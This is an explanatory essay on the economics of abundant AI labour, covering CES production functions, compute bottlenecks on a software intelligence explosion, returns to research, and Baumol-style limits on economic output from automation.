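# What would limit progress if AI labour became abundant: experiments in research and demand in the economy

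## The question and the economic ideas behind it

AI labour is research or other work that AI systems do, measured by how much human work it replaces. Economists who ask what would happen if it became abundant look at both the pace of technological progress, especially in software and computer chips, and output, which is the goods and services an economy produces. Abundant AI labour might make technology advance many times faster but raise output far less, because different shortages would limit each.

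Suppose several million AI researchers, each as capable as a good human researcher, start work tomorrow. Everything else stays the same, including the stock of chips, the factories, land and raw materials, and customers and their tastes. What speeds up, and by how much?

The number of researchers is within reach of existing hardware, on one assumption. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth theory that they revised in 2025, start from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 computations per second. If AI software were as capable and as efficient as the brain, they calculate, the Nvidia chips of early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers in the world. That capacity had doubled about every ten months for six years. (The calculation puts every chip to work running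 researchers. The case above is more generous, since it leaves today's chips free for other uses.)

AI systems doing research would read, calculate, write code and design things very quickly. But they would still have to try out their ideas, such as a better way to train AI models, and that takes experimental compute, the computing power used to test research ideas. Similarly, a building firm with free and unlimited architects still needs bricklayers, cement, land and a customer. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) points out that people now have 100 million times more transistors in a desktop computer than they had in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive, because they still have to decide what to compute.

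### How statisticians count output

The usual measure of output is gross domestic product (GDP). The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American figures, explains it using the example of a kayak manufacturer. The firm's revenue from kayaks is its gross output. The fibreglass, rubber, aluminium and energy it uses up are its intermediate inputs. Value added is gross output minus intermediate inputs, and it covers the employee's pay, taxes and the firm's profit. GDP is the sum of value added across all industries.

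Gross output is much larger than GDP because it counts the aluminium once when the smelter sells it and again in the price of the kayak. In the third quarter of 2021, US gross output was $41.8 trillion and GDP was $23.2 trillion, according to the web page *What is Gross Output?*. The difference matters for AI because much AI labour is an intermediate input. If a software firm pays an AI company $1 million for coding and passes the whole cost on to its customers, gross output rises by $2 million and GDP by $1 million. Growth in either measure means growth adjusted for inflation.

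### Elasticities, complements and substitutes

A production function gives the output obtainable from any combination of inputs. Economists describe it with elasticities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an elasticity as the percentage change in an output when one input changes by one percent and the others stay fixed. If output is the square root of labour, the elasticity is 0.5, so one percent more labour yields about half a percent more output.

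Elasticities can be found without experiments by looking at how a firm divides its spending. To keep its costs down, a firm shifts money between inputs until the last dollar spent on each brings the same gain. Cunningham and colleagues show that at this point each input's share of total cost equals its elasticity, provided that doubling all inputs doubles the result. So an input that takes 30% of the budget has an elasticity of 0.3. If the firm misjudges how much its inputs contribute, the cost shares reflect its beliefs and may differ from the true elasticities.

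Elasticities like these describe small changes. Millions of new researchers would be an enormous change, and its effect depends on how well the abundant input can replace the scarce ones. Gas and coal are substitutes in generating electricity, so with enough gas nobody needs coal. Lorries and drivers are complements, so a firm with a thousand lorries and one driver delivers about as much as a firm with one of each. Most pairs of inputs lie somewhere in between. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of the two inputs in use changes when their relative price changes by one percent.

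If σ is 0.5 and labour becomes 10% cheaper relative to machines, firms use only about 5% more labour per machine, so they spend a smaller share of their budget on labour. If σ were 2, they would use about 20% more, and labour's share of the budget would grow. The dividing line is σ = 1, so economists call inputs complements below 1 and substitutes above it. For labour and capital (machines, buildings and equipment) in today's economy, Trammell and Korinek put σ at no more than 1.

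The standard formula with this property is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution, or CES, production function:

Y = [(1 − s)K^ρ + sL^ρ]^(1/ρ)

L is the input that becomes abundant, and K is whatever stays scarce. Both equal 1 today, so Y does too. The number s is L's initial share of total cost. The parameter ρ expresses the elasticity of substitution, σ, on another scale, with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ and σ = 1/(1 − ρ). It is negative for complements and positive for substitutes. When σ = 1, ρ is zero and the formula simplifies to Y = K^(1−s) × L^s, known as Cobb–Douglas.

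### The ceiling

Now let L grow without limit while K stays at 1. If ρ is negative, L^ρ is 1 divided by an ever larger number. It shrinks towards zero, the second term in the brackets disappears, and what remains is

Y = (1 − s)^(1/ρ)

This is the ceiling, the most the result can rise when one input becomes unlimited and the others stay fixed. With s = 0.5, the ceiling is 0.5^(−1), or 2, when ρ = −1, and 0.5^(−5), or 32, when ρ = −0.2. For the same s, the formula gives the following values of Y between today and the ceiling.

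| ρ | σ | 2 times the labour | 10 times | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The column for a doubling of labour explains much of the disagreement about AI. Its three values are nearly the same, so an economist who observes a firm or industry while its labour doubles will struggle to tell which row applies. Yet the rows give very different results at a million times the labour. Estimates of ρ tend to come from data that cover a narrow range. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that applies the formula to AI research, points out that the ratio of labour to capital in the underlying data often varies only about twofold. Any ceiling calculated from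 such estimates therefore extrapolates far beyond the data.

The cost share matters as much as ρ does. If ρ stays at −0.2 but the abundant input initially accounts for 2% of costs instead of half, the ceiling falls from 32 to 1.11. With the same 2% share and ρ = −1, it is 1.02. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) derive the same formula for the whole US economy, where software is about 2% of GDP. They conclude that infinite productivity in everything software now does would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is one half. They call the tasks that remain scarce "weak links" because output cannot do without them and they improve slowly. Forethought sets s at one half for AI research. Much of the difference between large and small ceilings comes from whether the share is measured within AI research or across the whole economy, even when ρ is the same.

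### Speed and level

The two applications of the formula also define Y differently. Forethought uses it for the pace of progress in AI software, while Jones and Tonetti use it for the amount the economy produces.

Software efficiency is high when an AI system needs little computing power to reach a given capability. Hardware efficiency is the amount of computing that a dollar of chips provides. As an indication of the normal pace of software progress, Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. If a technology that doubles every year sped up 32-fold, it would double every eleven days and improve a thousandfold in under four months.

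With a ceiling of 2 on output, by contrast, the economy's output rises to twice what it would otherwise have been, and then AI adds no further gain. Growth is high during the rise, then falls back to the rate the scarce inputs allow. People who speak of AI "doubling GDP" may mean this one-off rise or a permanently higher growth rate, and the two have very different consequences after a few decades.

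How much a given rise in output adds to annual growth depends on how many years it takes. Doubling output in 15 years requires growth of 4.7% a year (2^(1/15) ≈ 1.047). The world economy grew 3.5% in 2025, and the International Monetary Fund expected growth in 2026 of 3.1% worldwide and 2.3% in the United States, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At 2.3% a year, output doubles in about 30 years. Doubling in 15 would therefore be remarkable for a rich country, but still far from what forecasters call explosive growth, meaning annual growth about ten times today's or more. (In formal models, the term means a growth rate that rises without limit in finite time.) If the AI-driven doubling came on top of ordinary American growth of 2.3%, the total would be about 7.1% a year for 15 years. A 32-fold rise in output over the same period would need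 26% a year. A rise of 2% over 15 years, as in the software example above, would add a little over a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth, which would be hard to detect in the statistics.

Faster research eventually raises economic output, since better technology lets the same inputs produce more, but the size of this effect is a separate question. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help AI systems improve algorithms from the broad capabilities useful in the rest of the economy, and they show that progress in algorithms can accelerate while economic output does not.

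### Why research gets harder

A jump in the pace of research may not last either. Growth economists commonly describe research with this equation:

growth in a technology = constant × effort^λ × technology^(−β)

Growth is the percentage rate at which the technology improves, and effort is the quantity of research that goes into it. The exponent λ measures how strongly growth responds to more effort in the short run. It is usually below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work and some steps have to wait for the results of others. The exponent β measures how much harder further improvement becomes as the technology advances. Researchers find the easy ideas early, so those who come later start from a better technology but have to work through longer and less promising lists of things to try. The same effort then produces a smaller percentage gain. Economists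 call this diminishing returns, or say that ideas get harder to find.

If research effort rises by one percent and stays there, the technology's growth rate immediately rises by λ percent, and the technology moves ahead of its old path. The further ahead it gets, the more β reduces its growth rate. The two effects balance when the technology is λ/β percent ahead of where it would have been. This ratio, r = λ/β, is called the returns to research. When growth is steady, economists can measure r without knowing λ or β separately, by dividing the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of research effort. For the economy as a whole, Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about one third. Taken literally, that means making technology twice as good takes eight times as much research.

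An example shows how this combines with the ceiling. Suppose that unlimited AI labour has raised the pace of software progress 32-fold, that software used to double every year, and that β = 1, so that each doubling halves the growth rate. Chips stay fixed, and better software does not reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Software then doubles five times in about 17 months instead of five years. At that point it is 32 times better, and its growth rate is back to its level before the acceleration. Under these conditions, even an acceleration this large produces only a large one-off gain that arrives early.

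Research effort can offset the slowdown if it grows along with the technology. When the technology is AI, better software means more and better AI researchers. If effort rises in proportion to software efficiency, the equation becomes growth = constant × technology^(λ−β), and growth speeds up as the technology improves whenever λ is larger than β, that is, whenever r is above 1. Progress that keeps speeding up in this way, with no growth in outside inputs such as people or chips, is self-sustaining acceleration. But near a ceiling, extra AI labour adds almost nothing to effective research effort, so effort no longer rises in proportion and progress slows down even if r is well above 1. A high estimate of r therefore doesn't show that progress would keep speeding up unless something is also known about ρ.

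### What people mean by a limit on demand

The opening case kept the customers unchanged, but some economists expect customers to be the real constraint. "Demand will limit growth" can mean three separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

One claim is that spending on a good often falls as it gets cheaper, because buyers don't increase their purchases enough to offset the lower price. Each good counts towards growth in real GDP roughly in proportion to spending on it, so further improvement in the cheap good adds less and less to growth. The CES formula includes this effect. With s = 0.5 and ρ = −1, a tenfold increase in labour cuts its share of costs from 50% to 9%, as buyers shift their spending to the things that stayed scarce.

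Another limit is that people prefer some goods and services because a human provides them. Trammell and Korinek report Korinek's conjecture that demand for human labour may survive full automation in childcare, sport, the arts and religious services, and in human oversight of AI systems' values. A machine might do the same work just as well and still not be a substitute, because the customer is partly paying for the person. Better AI would not remove this limit, although a change in tastes might.

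The argument that there would be too few buyers is that, if AI replaces workers, wages may fall and income may move to the owners of capital, who on average save more of it. Trammell and Korinek note that people who live mainly on wages currently have lower saving rates. Total spending could then fall short of what the economy can produce, leaving factories idle. Whether that happens depends on how the savings are used, because investing them in new chips and power stations is also spending.

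## Models in which research waits for experiments

Researchers usually can't tell from reading the code whether a change to an AI model will improve it, so they train one model with the change and one without, and compare them. If the change looks promising, they test it in larger runs, because some improvements fade as models grow and others only appear in large ones. Each step occupies chips for hours or weeks, and researchers use the results to decide what to try next.

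If a laboratory's chips can run 100 such tests a week but it has too few people to think up and program 100 good ones, hiring more people helps a lot. Once the chips are busy, extra researchers can still help by thinking up more ideas, so that the laboratory can choose better tests, but the gain shrinks as the number of ideas grows. If the value of ideas follows a bell curve and, generously, researchers can rank their ideas perfectly before testing any of them, the best of 10 ideas is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one. For the best of 100 the figure is 2.5, for the best of 1,000 it is 3.2 and for the best of 10,000 it is 3.9.

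*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) describes a disagreement over how far labour can replace experiments. More labour can replace some experiments through careful design and small-scale trials, but sceptics hold that ideas eventually have to go through tests that need a lot of computing. They add that ideas get harder to find, so each new advance takes more experiments than the last, and progress slows once a laboratory is using its chips as well as it can.

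### Ceilings on the pace of research

In a Forethought note on compute bottlenecks, Tom Davidson puts the sceptics' argument into the CES formula. L is AI research labour, K is experimental compute, which stays at today's level, and Y is the pace of software progress. The equal starting weights (s = 0.5) are a reasonable guess, since AI companies currently pay a great deal for both researchers and chips. The ceilings below are Davidson's, and the last column follows from the same formula.

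| ρ | σ | Maximum speed-up | Labour needed for half the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | Today's amount |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 6 times today's |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 | 17 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 14,000 times |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 | 2.5 million times |

Economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, so they are consistent with nearly every outcome from a barely noticeable change to a hundredfold acceleration.

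*Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by the research group Epoch AI, argues for the low end. Epoch AI concedes that nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research, so it looks to other industries. One study put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7. Epoch AI argues that with a value this low, a software-driven acceleration would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. (A σ of 0.7 gives a ceiling of about 5. Davidson rounds ρ to −0.4 and gets 6.) Epoch AI also notes that software libraries and laboratory equipment have already automated large parts of research without any explosion of progress, as one would expect if the remaining tasks limited overall progress.

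Davidson couldn't tell where the "less than tenfold" came from, but a small calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose software efficiency A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of ln 3, or about 1.10 a year, which would triple it in a year if the rate held. Suppose also that λ = β = 1, so that growth is proportional to research effort and each doubling of efficiency halves it. Then

growth = ln 3 × effort / A

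With effort unchanged, A gains 1.1 a year and stands at 2.1 after a year. If unlimited AI labour raises effort to its ceiling of 6, A gains 6.6 a year and stands at 7.6 after a year. But proportional growth falls back to its starting rate after only nine months, when A reaches 6, six times its initial level, and it keeps slowing from there. After two years A is 14.2, against 3.2 with effort unchanged.

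*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of equation but without a ceiling. It assumes full automation, returns to research in line with past data, and no shortage of compute or data. Under these assumptions, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months and is still accelerating.

### Is AI research like a factory?

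Davidson thinks ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, well above the manufacturing figure. One reason is that the data behind the manufacturing estimates cover a narrow range. Another is that studies covering longer periods tend to find higher values of ρ. This may be because, as Charles Jones suggests, a firm with a sudden influx of workers can't use them well at first but in time finds methods of production that suit its new mix of inputs. Factories need years to do this, but AI researchers who think quickly might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

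This weakens the case for a low ceiling more than it supports a high one. If nobody has data on a thousandfold increase in labour, the true curve could flatten earlier or later than the CES formula predicts. A factory that reorganises over ten years also buys different machines, while the AI researchers in this scenario can use only the chips they already have.

Economic estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company, instead of the median one. Their median answer was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but six times is also the maximum speed-up possible if ρ = −0.4, and here it would come from talent that already exists, without any superhuman ability. If both numbers are right,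 the best human researchers are already about as useful as a researcher can be.

Davidson asked AI researchers what they could do with unlimited help, and finds any ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. Researchers could shrink experiments, stop failing ones early, speed up all the software involved and think much longer about what to test. There is fair reason to distrust the comparison with manufacturing, because a washing-machine factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment. But the figure of 10 is still a judgement about what such help would achieve.

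Chan and colleagues suggest considering the reverse case: AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers as today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. That is likely true, but the gain from adding researchers could still have a low ceiling. With ρ = −0.4, a tenth of the labour cuts the pace to a quarter, while ten times the labour raises it only 2.4-fold.

Davidson also argues that CES describes a process limited by its weakest link, while progress in AI may depend on the strongest one. Researchers could improve the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, or have AI systems generate training data for their successors. If one of these routes needs little compute, researchers will take it, and the relevant ρ is the most favourable one. But each route has a limited number of easy ideas, and as these run out, researchers have to return to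 routes that need more compute. Some low-compute routes may also depend on information that no data centre can produce. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* names real-world data alongside experimental compute as a main bottleneck.

### Do better algorithms allow more experiments?

Davidson's most important reply is that the number of experiments can grow even if the number of chips is fixed, contrary to what has been assumed so far. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* reports that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past.

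In the example above, if the number of experiments rises in proportion to A, the ceiling on effort rises from 6 to 6A, which exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Growth then stays at six times its initial rate, and after a year software is 3^6 = 729 times as efficient, instead of 7.6 times. With a fixed number of experiments, even ρ = −0.15, the top of the range of economists' estimates, would make it only about 113 times as efficient.

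Sceptics answer that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and that the compute these require doesn't fall. Imagine a company with 100,000 chips that learns mainly from tests on 1,000 of them, so it can run 100 tests at a time. Its algorithms then become twice as efficient. It could now repeat last year's tests on 500 chips each, but it no longer wants to, because its best model has improved too. A test at one per cent of the new scale still takes 1,000 chips, so the company still runs 100 at a time. Chan and colleagues also argue in a note that greater efficiency doesn't by itself remove the bottleneck, because it benefits experiments and full training runs in the same proportion.

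Davidson answers that researchers might learn to extrapolate from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of a company's compute. Davidson also argues that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, progress should already have slowed. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithms have kept improving.

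The historical argument is good but not decisive. The number of researchers grew over the same decade, which may have hidden a slowdown. A worldwide count can also fall while each leading company keeps its own count steady by spending more. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, adds that the meaning of "small" has changed. A test on a few hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips is small beside a full training run, but it uses far more computing power than almost anyone had a few years earlier. Such mid-sized tests may have been enough to find improvements that only help at scale. If so, past progress relied on experiments that kept growing in absolute size, and that growth would stop if the stock of chips stopped growing.

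The main open question is therefore whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. A reply to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* on the forum LessWrong points out that an improvement needn't work equally well at small scale, as long as small runs let researchers predict how well it will work at large scale. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small models in some cases and might get better at it, but they call the evidence mixed. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ don't settle the question either, because they imply that labour and compute are substitutes when all compute is counted, but complements when only near-frontier experiments are counted.

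Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that, despite these bottlenecks, software alone could raise effective training compute (physical computing multiplied by software efficiency) at least 100,000-fold in under a year. *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, shares two authors with *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. It considers a shortage of experiments one of several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, and doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that new experiments are the best way to improve them.

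### Formulas other than CES

One problem with the CES formula is that it treats its two inputs alike. With ρ = −0.4, giving today's researchers unlimited chips would also speed up progress at most sixfold. If compute per researcher rose a thousandfold from equal weights, compute's share of research costs should fall from 50% to 6%. Yet AI companies still spend heavily on chips after very large increases in compute per researcher since the early 2010s.

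People discussing Davidson's note online have suggested several fixes. The simplest keeps CES but replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments. That number has not grown, so companies would have to keep buying chips just to maintain it, which is consistent with their behaviour.

Another proposal treats compute and labour asymmetrically. More compute always speeds up research, and labour multiplies the result by a factor that levels off at, say, 10, however many chips there are. This captures the intuition that careful thought can get only so much out of an experiment. Oddly, it also implies that if chips and researchers grew in step for long enough, further researchers would eventually be worth nothing.

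Davidson tried out a formula for experiments that have to be run one after another, in which weekly progress equals log(1000 + √(L × E)), where L is the number of researchers and E is the number of near-frontier experiments. Weekly progress has no ceiling under this formula, but it is already about 7 with hardly any research, and once the inputs are large, each hundredfold increase in researchers adds only 2.3. Davidson doesn't believe the formula, because in other sciences it would mean that expanding research beyond a certain size was pointless. It is at best a sketch, since it would also give steady progress with no researchers at all.

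A deeper criticism is that CES only describes one moment. It shows how much today's researchers can do with today's chips, whereas an acceleration depends on how today's discoveries change both inputs tomorrow. The growth equation can include this:

growth = constant × E^κ × L^λ × A^(−β)

E is the number of useful experiments, and κ measures how strongly growth responds to them. Suppose better software raises E in proportion to A^a and AI labour in proportion to A^b. Growth speeds up whenever aκ + bλ exceeds β. With κ = λ = 0.5, β = 0.75 and a = b = 1, the sum is 1 and progress accelerates. If near-frontier experiments never come to need less compute, a is zero, the sum is 0.5 and progress slows down. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses a simulation of this general kind, in which experimental compute stays constant and AI labour rises in proportion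 to software.

This equation multiplies the inputs, so enough of one can always make up for a shortage of the other. Replacing the product with a CES function brings the ceiling back, but if a is above zero, the ceiling rises as software improves. The dispute over near-frontier experiments is therefore about the value of a, which matters under either formula.

### Duplicated work and waiting time

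Even a laboratory with plenty of chips can't make unlimited use of extra researchers, because researchers duplicate some of one another's work. A λ below 1 in the growth equation accounts for this duplication, but the equation still implies that progress could be arbitrarily fast with enough researchers.

Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to identify an improvement, install it and test it, usually several times. Trammell therefore adds another input, "parallelization technology", which covers the tools and methods for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. The scarcer of the two inputs, researchers or parallelization technology, limits effective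 research effort.

In AI research, this limit comes from training runs and from coordination between researchers. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each run. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating one another's work and learn from one another's results. Trammell expects them to be much better at this than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and logs immediately. That would be a large one-off gain. But copies of one system share the same biases, so a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Bohr did.

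The outcome depends on how quickly methods of coordination improve. If they keep pace with the growth in research effort, the standard conclusions hold. If they improve more slowly than effort but faster than the technology itself, progress still accelerates, though less sharply. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate, but the rate won't keep rising indefinitely. Historical estimates of the returns to research can't distinguish these outcomes, because the number of researchers has never grown fast enough to test them. Trammell proposes giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time and measuring when extra agents stop helping.

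Time can limit progress even when coordination is perfect. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) studies how long each loop takes when AI systems help to build their successors. If a loop takes at least three months, a year contains at most four, however large each improvement is. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but explosive growth in the formal sense, where the growth rate rises without limit in finite time, requires the loop time to shrink towards zero. Chan and colleagues note that long training runs currently take three months or more. Companies can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training, or by training more efficiently, but nobody knows how much shorter it can get.

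### Tasks that still need people

The models above assume that AI can do all the thinking in AI research. If it can do only part, people become another scarce input. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* models AI's effect on any field of research as depending on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies a similar approach to AI research and examines when progress would keep accelerating if the numbers of chips and human researchers were fixed.

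Tadepalli argues that the standard equation is flawed because it counts researchers in units of effort, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. To avoid this, Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. Capability, α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency, which includes doing the same task better, is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing. The tasks are complements, with σ = 0.61 in the main calculation.

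If efficiency improves without limit while capability stands still, the human tasks hold everything up. The most research that L people can then support is

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

When AI can do half the tasks, the ceiling on research effort is about 6 times what the people could do alone, and at 90% it is about 370 times. Part of the gain comes from people moving to the tasks that remain. Greater capability raises this ceiling but doesn't supply any labour. If capability improves and efficiency doesn't, the company spreads the same amount of AI work over more tasks, and total effort can never exceed that of its people and its existing AI systems combined. For progress to keep accelerating, capability and efficiency must both improve fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

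Tadepalli expresses each condition as a ratio that must be above 1. The ratio for efficiency is its growth rate divided by that of research labour. Efficiency has grown at about 0.92 a year (2.5-fold) and staff at leading AI companies at about 0.86 (2.4-fold), so the ratio is 1.07, barely above 1.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If long tasks are as rare as METR's test tasks suggest, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to additional computing, and arrives at a ratio of 3.45.

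Both figures are very uncertain. In 200,000 random draws from the plausible range of each input, both conditions held in 49%, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration, since it depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence. The finding that efficiency is the tighter constraint is more robust, as efficiency had the lower ratio in 80% of draws. When efficiency growth was in the slowest fifth of draws, an acceleration never occurred, and when it was in the fastest fifth, one occurred in 85% of draws. Published estimates of efficiency growth differ more than tenfold, from 0.09 to 1.17 a year.

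Some of Tadepalli's simplifications probably make acceleration look too hard. In the model, people always keep some of the tasks, and an AI system with better judgement than any human about what to investigate counts only as a more efficient worker. The treatment of computing makes acceleration look too easy, because all the chips run AI researchers and none run experiments. Software could therefore meet both conditions and progress could still stall for lack of experiments.

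## Models in which output waits for the tasks machines do poorly

In Tadepalli's model of AI research, the tasks that still need people delay everything else. Economists have long studied the same pattern in the production of ordinary goods and services, where the work that improves slowly includes nursing and plumbing as well as thinking.

### Baumol's cost disease

On an imaginary island, 100 workers either make shirts or cut hair. At first, each worker makes one shirt or gives one haircut a day. The islanders always want equal numbers of shirts and haircuts, so at first 50 people work in each trade. Then better machines double each shirtmaker's output every ten years, while the time a haircut takes stays the same.

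| Year | Shirts per shirtmaker | Shirtmakers | Daily output of each good | Growth over the past ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 50 | – |
| 10 | 2 | 33 | 67 | 33% |
| 20 | 4 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 30 | 8 | 11 | 89 | 11% |
| 40 | 16 | 6 | 94 | 6% |

Workers can change trades, so both trades pay the same. If the machines cost almost nothing, each trade's share of spending equals its share of workers, and shirts fall from half of all spending to 6%. Over forty years, the price of a haircut rises from one shirt to 16, although barbers work as before. William Baumol described this effect in 1967, and economists call it Baumol's cost disease.

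The island's growth rate at any moment is the rate at which shirtmaking improves multiplied by the share of spending that goes on shirts. Shirtmaking improves by about 7% a year throughout, but its share of spending shrinks, so overall growth falls from about 3% a year in the first decade to 0.6% in the fourth. However good the machines become, the island can't produce more than 100 shirts and 100 haircuts a day, because nearly everyone would already be cutting hair.

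In the extreme case, σ = 0, people want equal numbers of each good whatever the price. If σ is between 0 and 1, shirts' share of spending still shrinks, but more slowly. If σ is above 1, their share grows, and overall growth speeds up towards 7%.

### What happens as machines take over more tasks

On the island, machines only ever help with shirts. Automation also lets machines take on work that people used to do. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a book chapter from 2019, combine this with Baumol's idea. In their model, output requires a large number of tasks, which are complements. People do a task until it becomes possible to automate it, and machines do it from then on. If m is the share of tasks that machines do, and the machines (K) and workers (L) are spread evenly over their tasks, output is

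Y = A × [m(K/m)^ρ + (1 − m)(L/(1 − m))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where A is the general level of technology. However plentiful machines become, as long as m stays below 1, output can't exceed

A × L / (1 − m)^(1/(1 − σ))

This applies Tadepalli's limit on research effort to the whole economy. With σ = 0.3 and 90% of tasks automated, output can reach at most 27 times what the same people would produce without machines. After that, it grows only as fast as technology and the workforce do.

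Growth can continue if machines keep taking over more tasks. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Workers crowd onto fewer and fewer tasks, and growth settles at a steady 2% a year. Eventually machines do almost everything, yet their owners receive only about a third of all income, because the things machines make have become so cheap. This may explain how a long history of automation could coincide with stable growth and a stable division of income. But the steady path requires automation to be the only kind of progress. If machines also get better at the tasks they already do, growth or the owners' share of income tends to rise over time.

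When m reaches 1, labour drops out of the formula and output is A × K. Suppose the machines are worth 2.5 years of output, a fifth of output goes into new ones, and 5% wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows by 3% a year. If technology makes each machine twice as productive, the stock grows by 11% a year at the same investment rate, and by 27% after another doubling. Growth keeps accelerating as long as technology improves, though it remains finite at every date. If machines also do all the research, and ideas don't get harder to find too quickly, growth becomes explosive in the formal sense.

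With σ = 1, no task would be essential, and automating only part of production and research could be enough for explosive growth. (Trammell found an error in the original proof of this result and supplied a correct one.)

Even full automation of research might not be enough to sustain progress, since AI can replace researchers but can't increase the number of discoveries left to make. Physical laws also limit some essential technologies. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, while the laws of thermodynamics leave power stations little room to improve. Electricity supply might therefore limit growth even in an economy with unlimited computing.

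### How much would free tasks add to output?

The ceiling formula gives a quick estimate. Written with σ instead of ρ, the most that output can rise when tasks with a cost share of s become free is a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

For example, if people do all the work in an economy where σ = 0.2, and tasks that account for 40% of costs become free, the formula gives 1.14, so output rises by 14%.

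This leaves 40% of the workforce idle. If they all move to the remaining tasks and are as productive as the people already doing them, each remaining task gets 1.67 times as much labour, and output rises by a further factor of 1.67, for a total gain of 89%. Neither figure is a forecast, but comparing them shows how much the gain depends on what the displaced workers do next.

Jones and Tonetti make a similar calculation for cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and they assume half of this pays for cognitive tasks, so s is one third. With σ = 0.3, making these tasks free raises GDP by about 19% (they round down to 18%). With σ = 0.5 the gain is 50%, and with σ = 0.75 it is 238%.

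The 19% estimate also assumes that displaced workers do no other work. If they all moved into manual work, the labour available for it would double, and the same formula would give a gain of about 48% with the number of machines unchanged. Retraining that many people would take years, and some would be poor at the new work, so 19% may be the better estimate at first, but it is probably too low over a longer period.

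### Jones and Tonetti's account of past growth

In practice, automation happens gradually. Jones and Tonetti estimate how much it contributed to American growth between 1950 and 2023, and then use the results to simulate the future. Their paper is still marked preliminary, and this account follows version 0.4, from March 2026, except where noted.

They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate what share of tasks machines were doing at each date. The tool first listed 100 or more essential tasks per industry, such as engine assembly or exterior painting in carmaking. Each task had to exist both in 1950 and today, and people had to be able to do it in principle. The tool then estimated how far each task had been automated, at intervals of about ten years. For American private business as a whole, the average rises from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023, so machines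 took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

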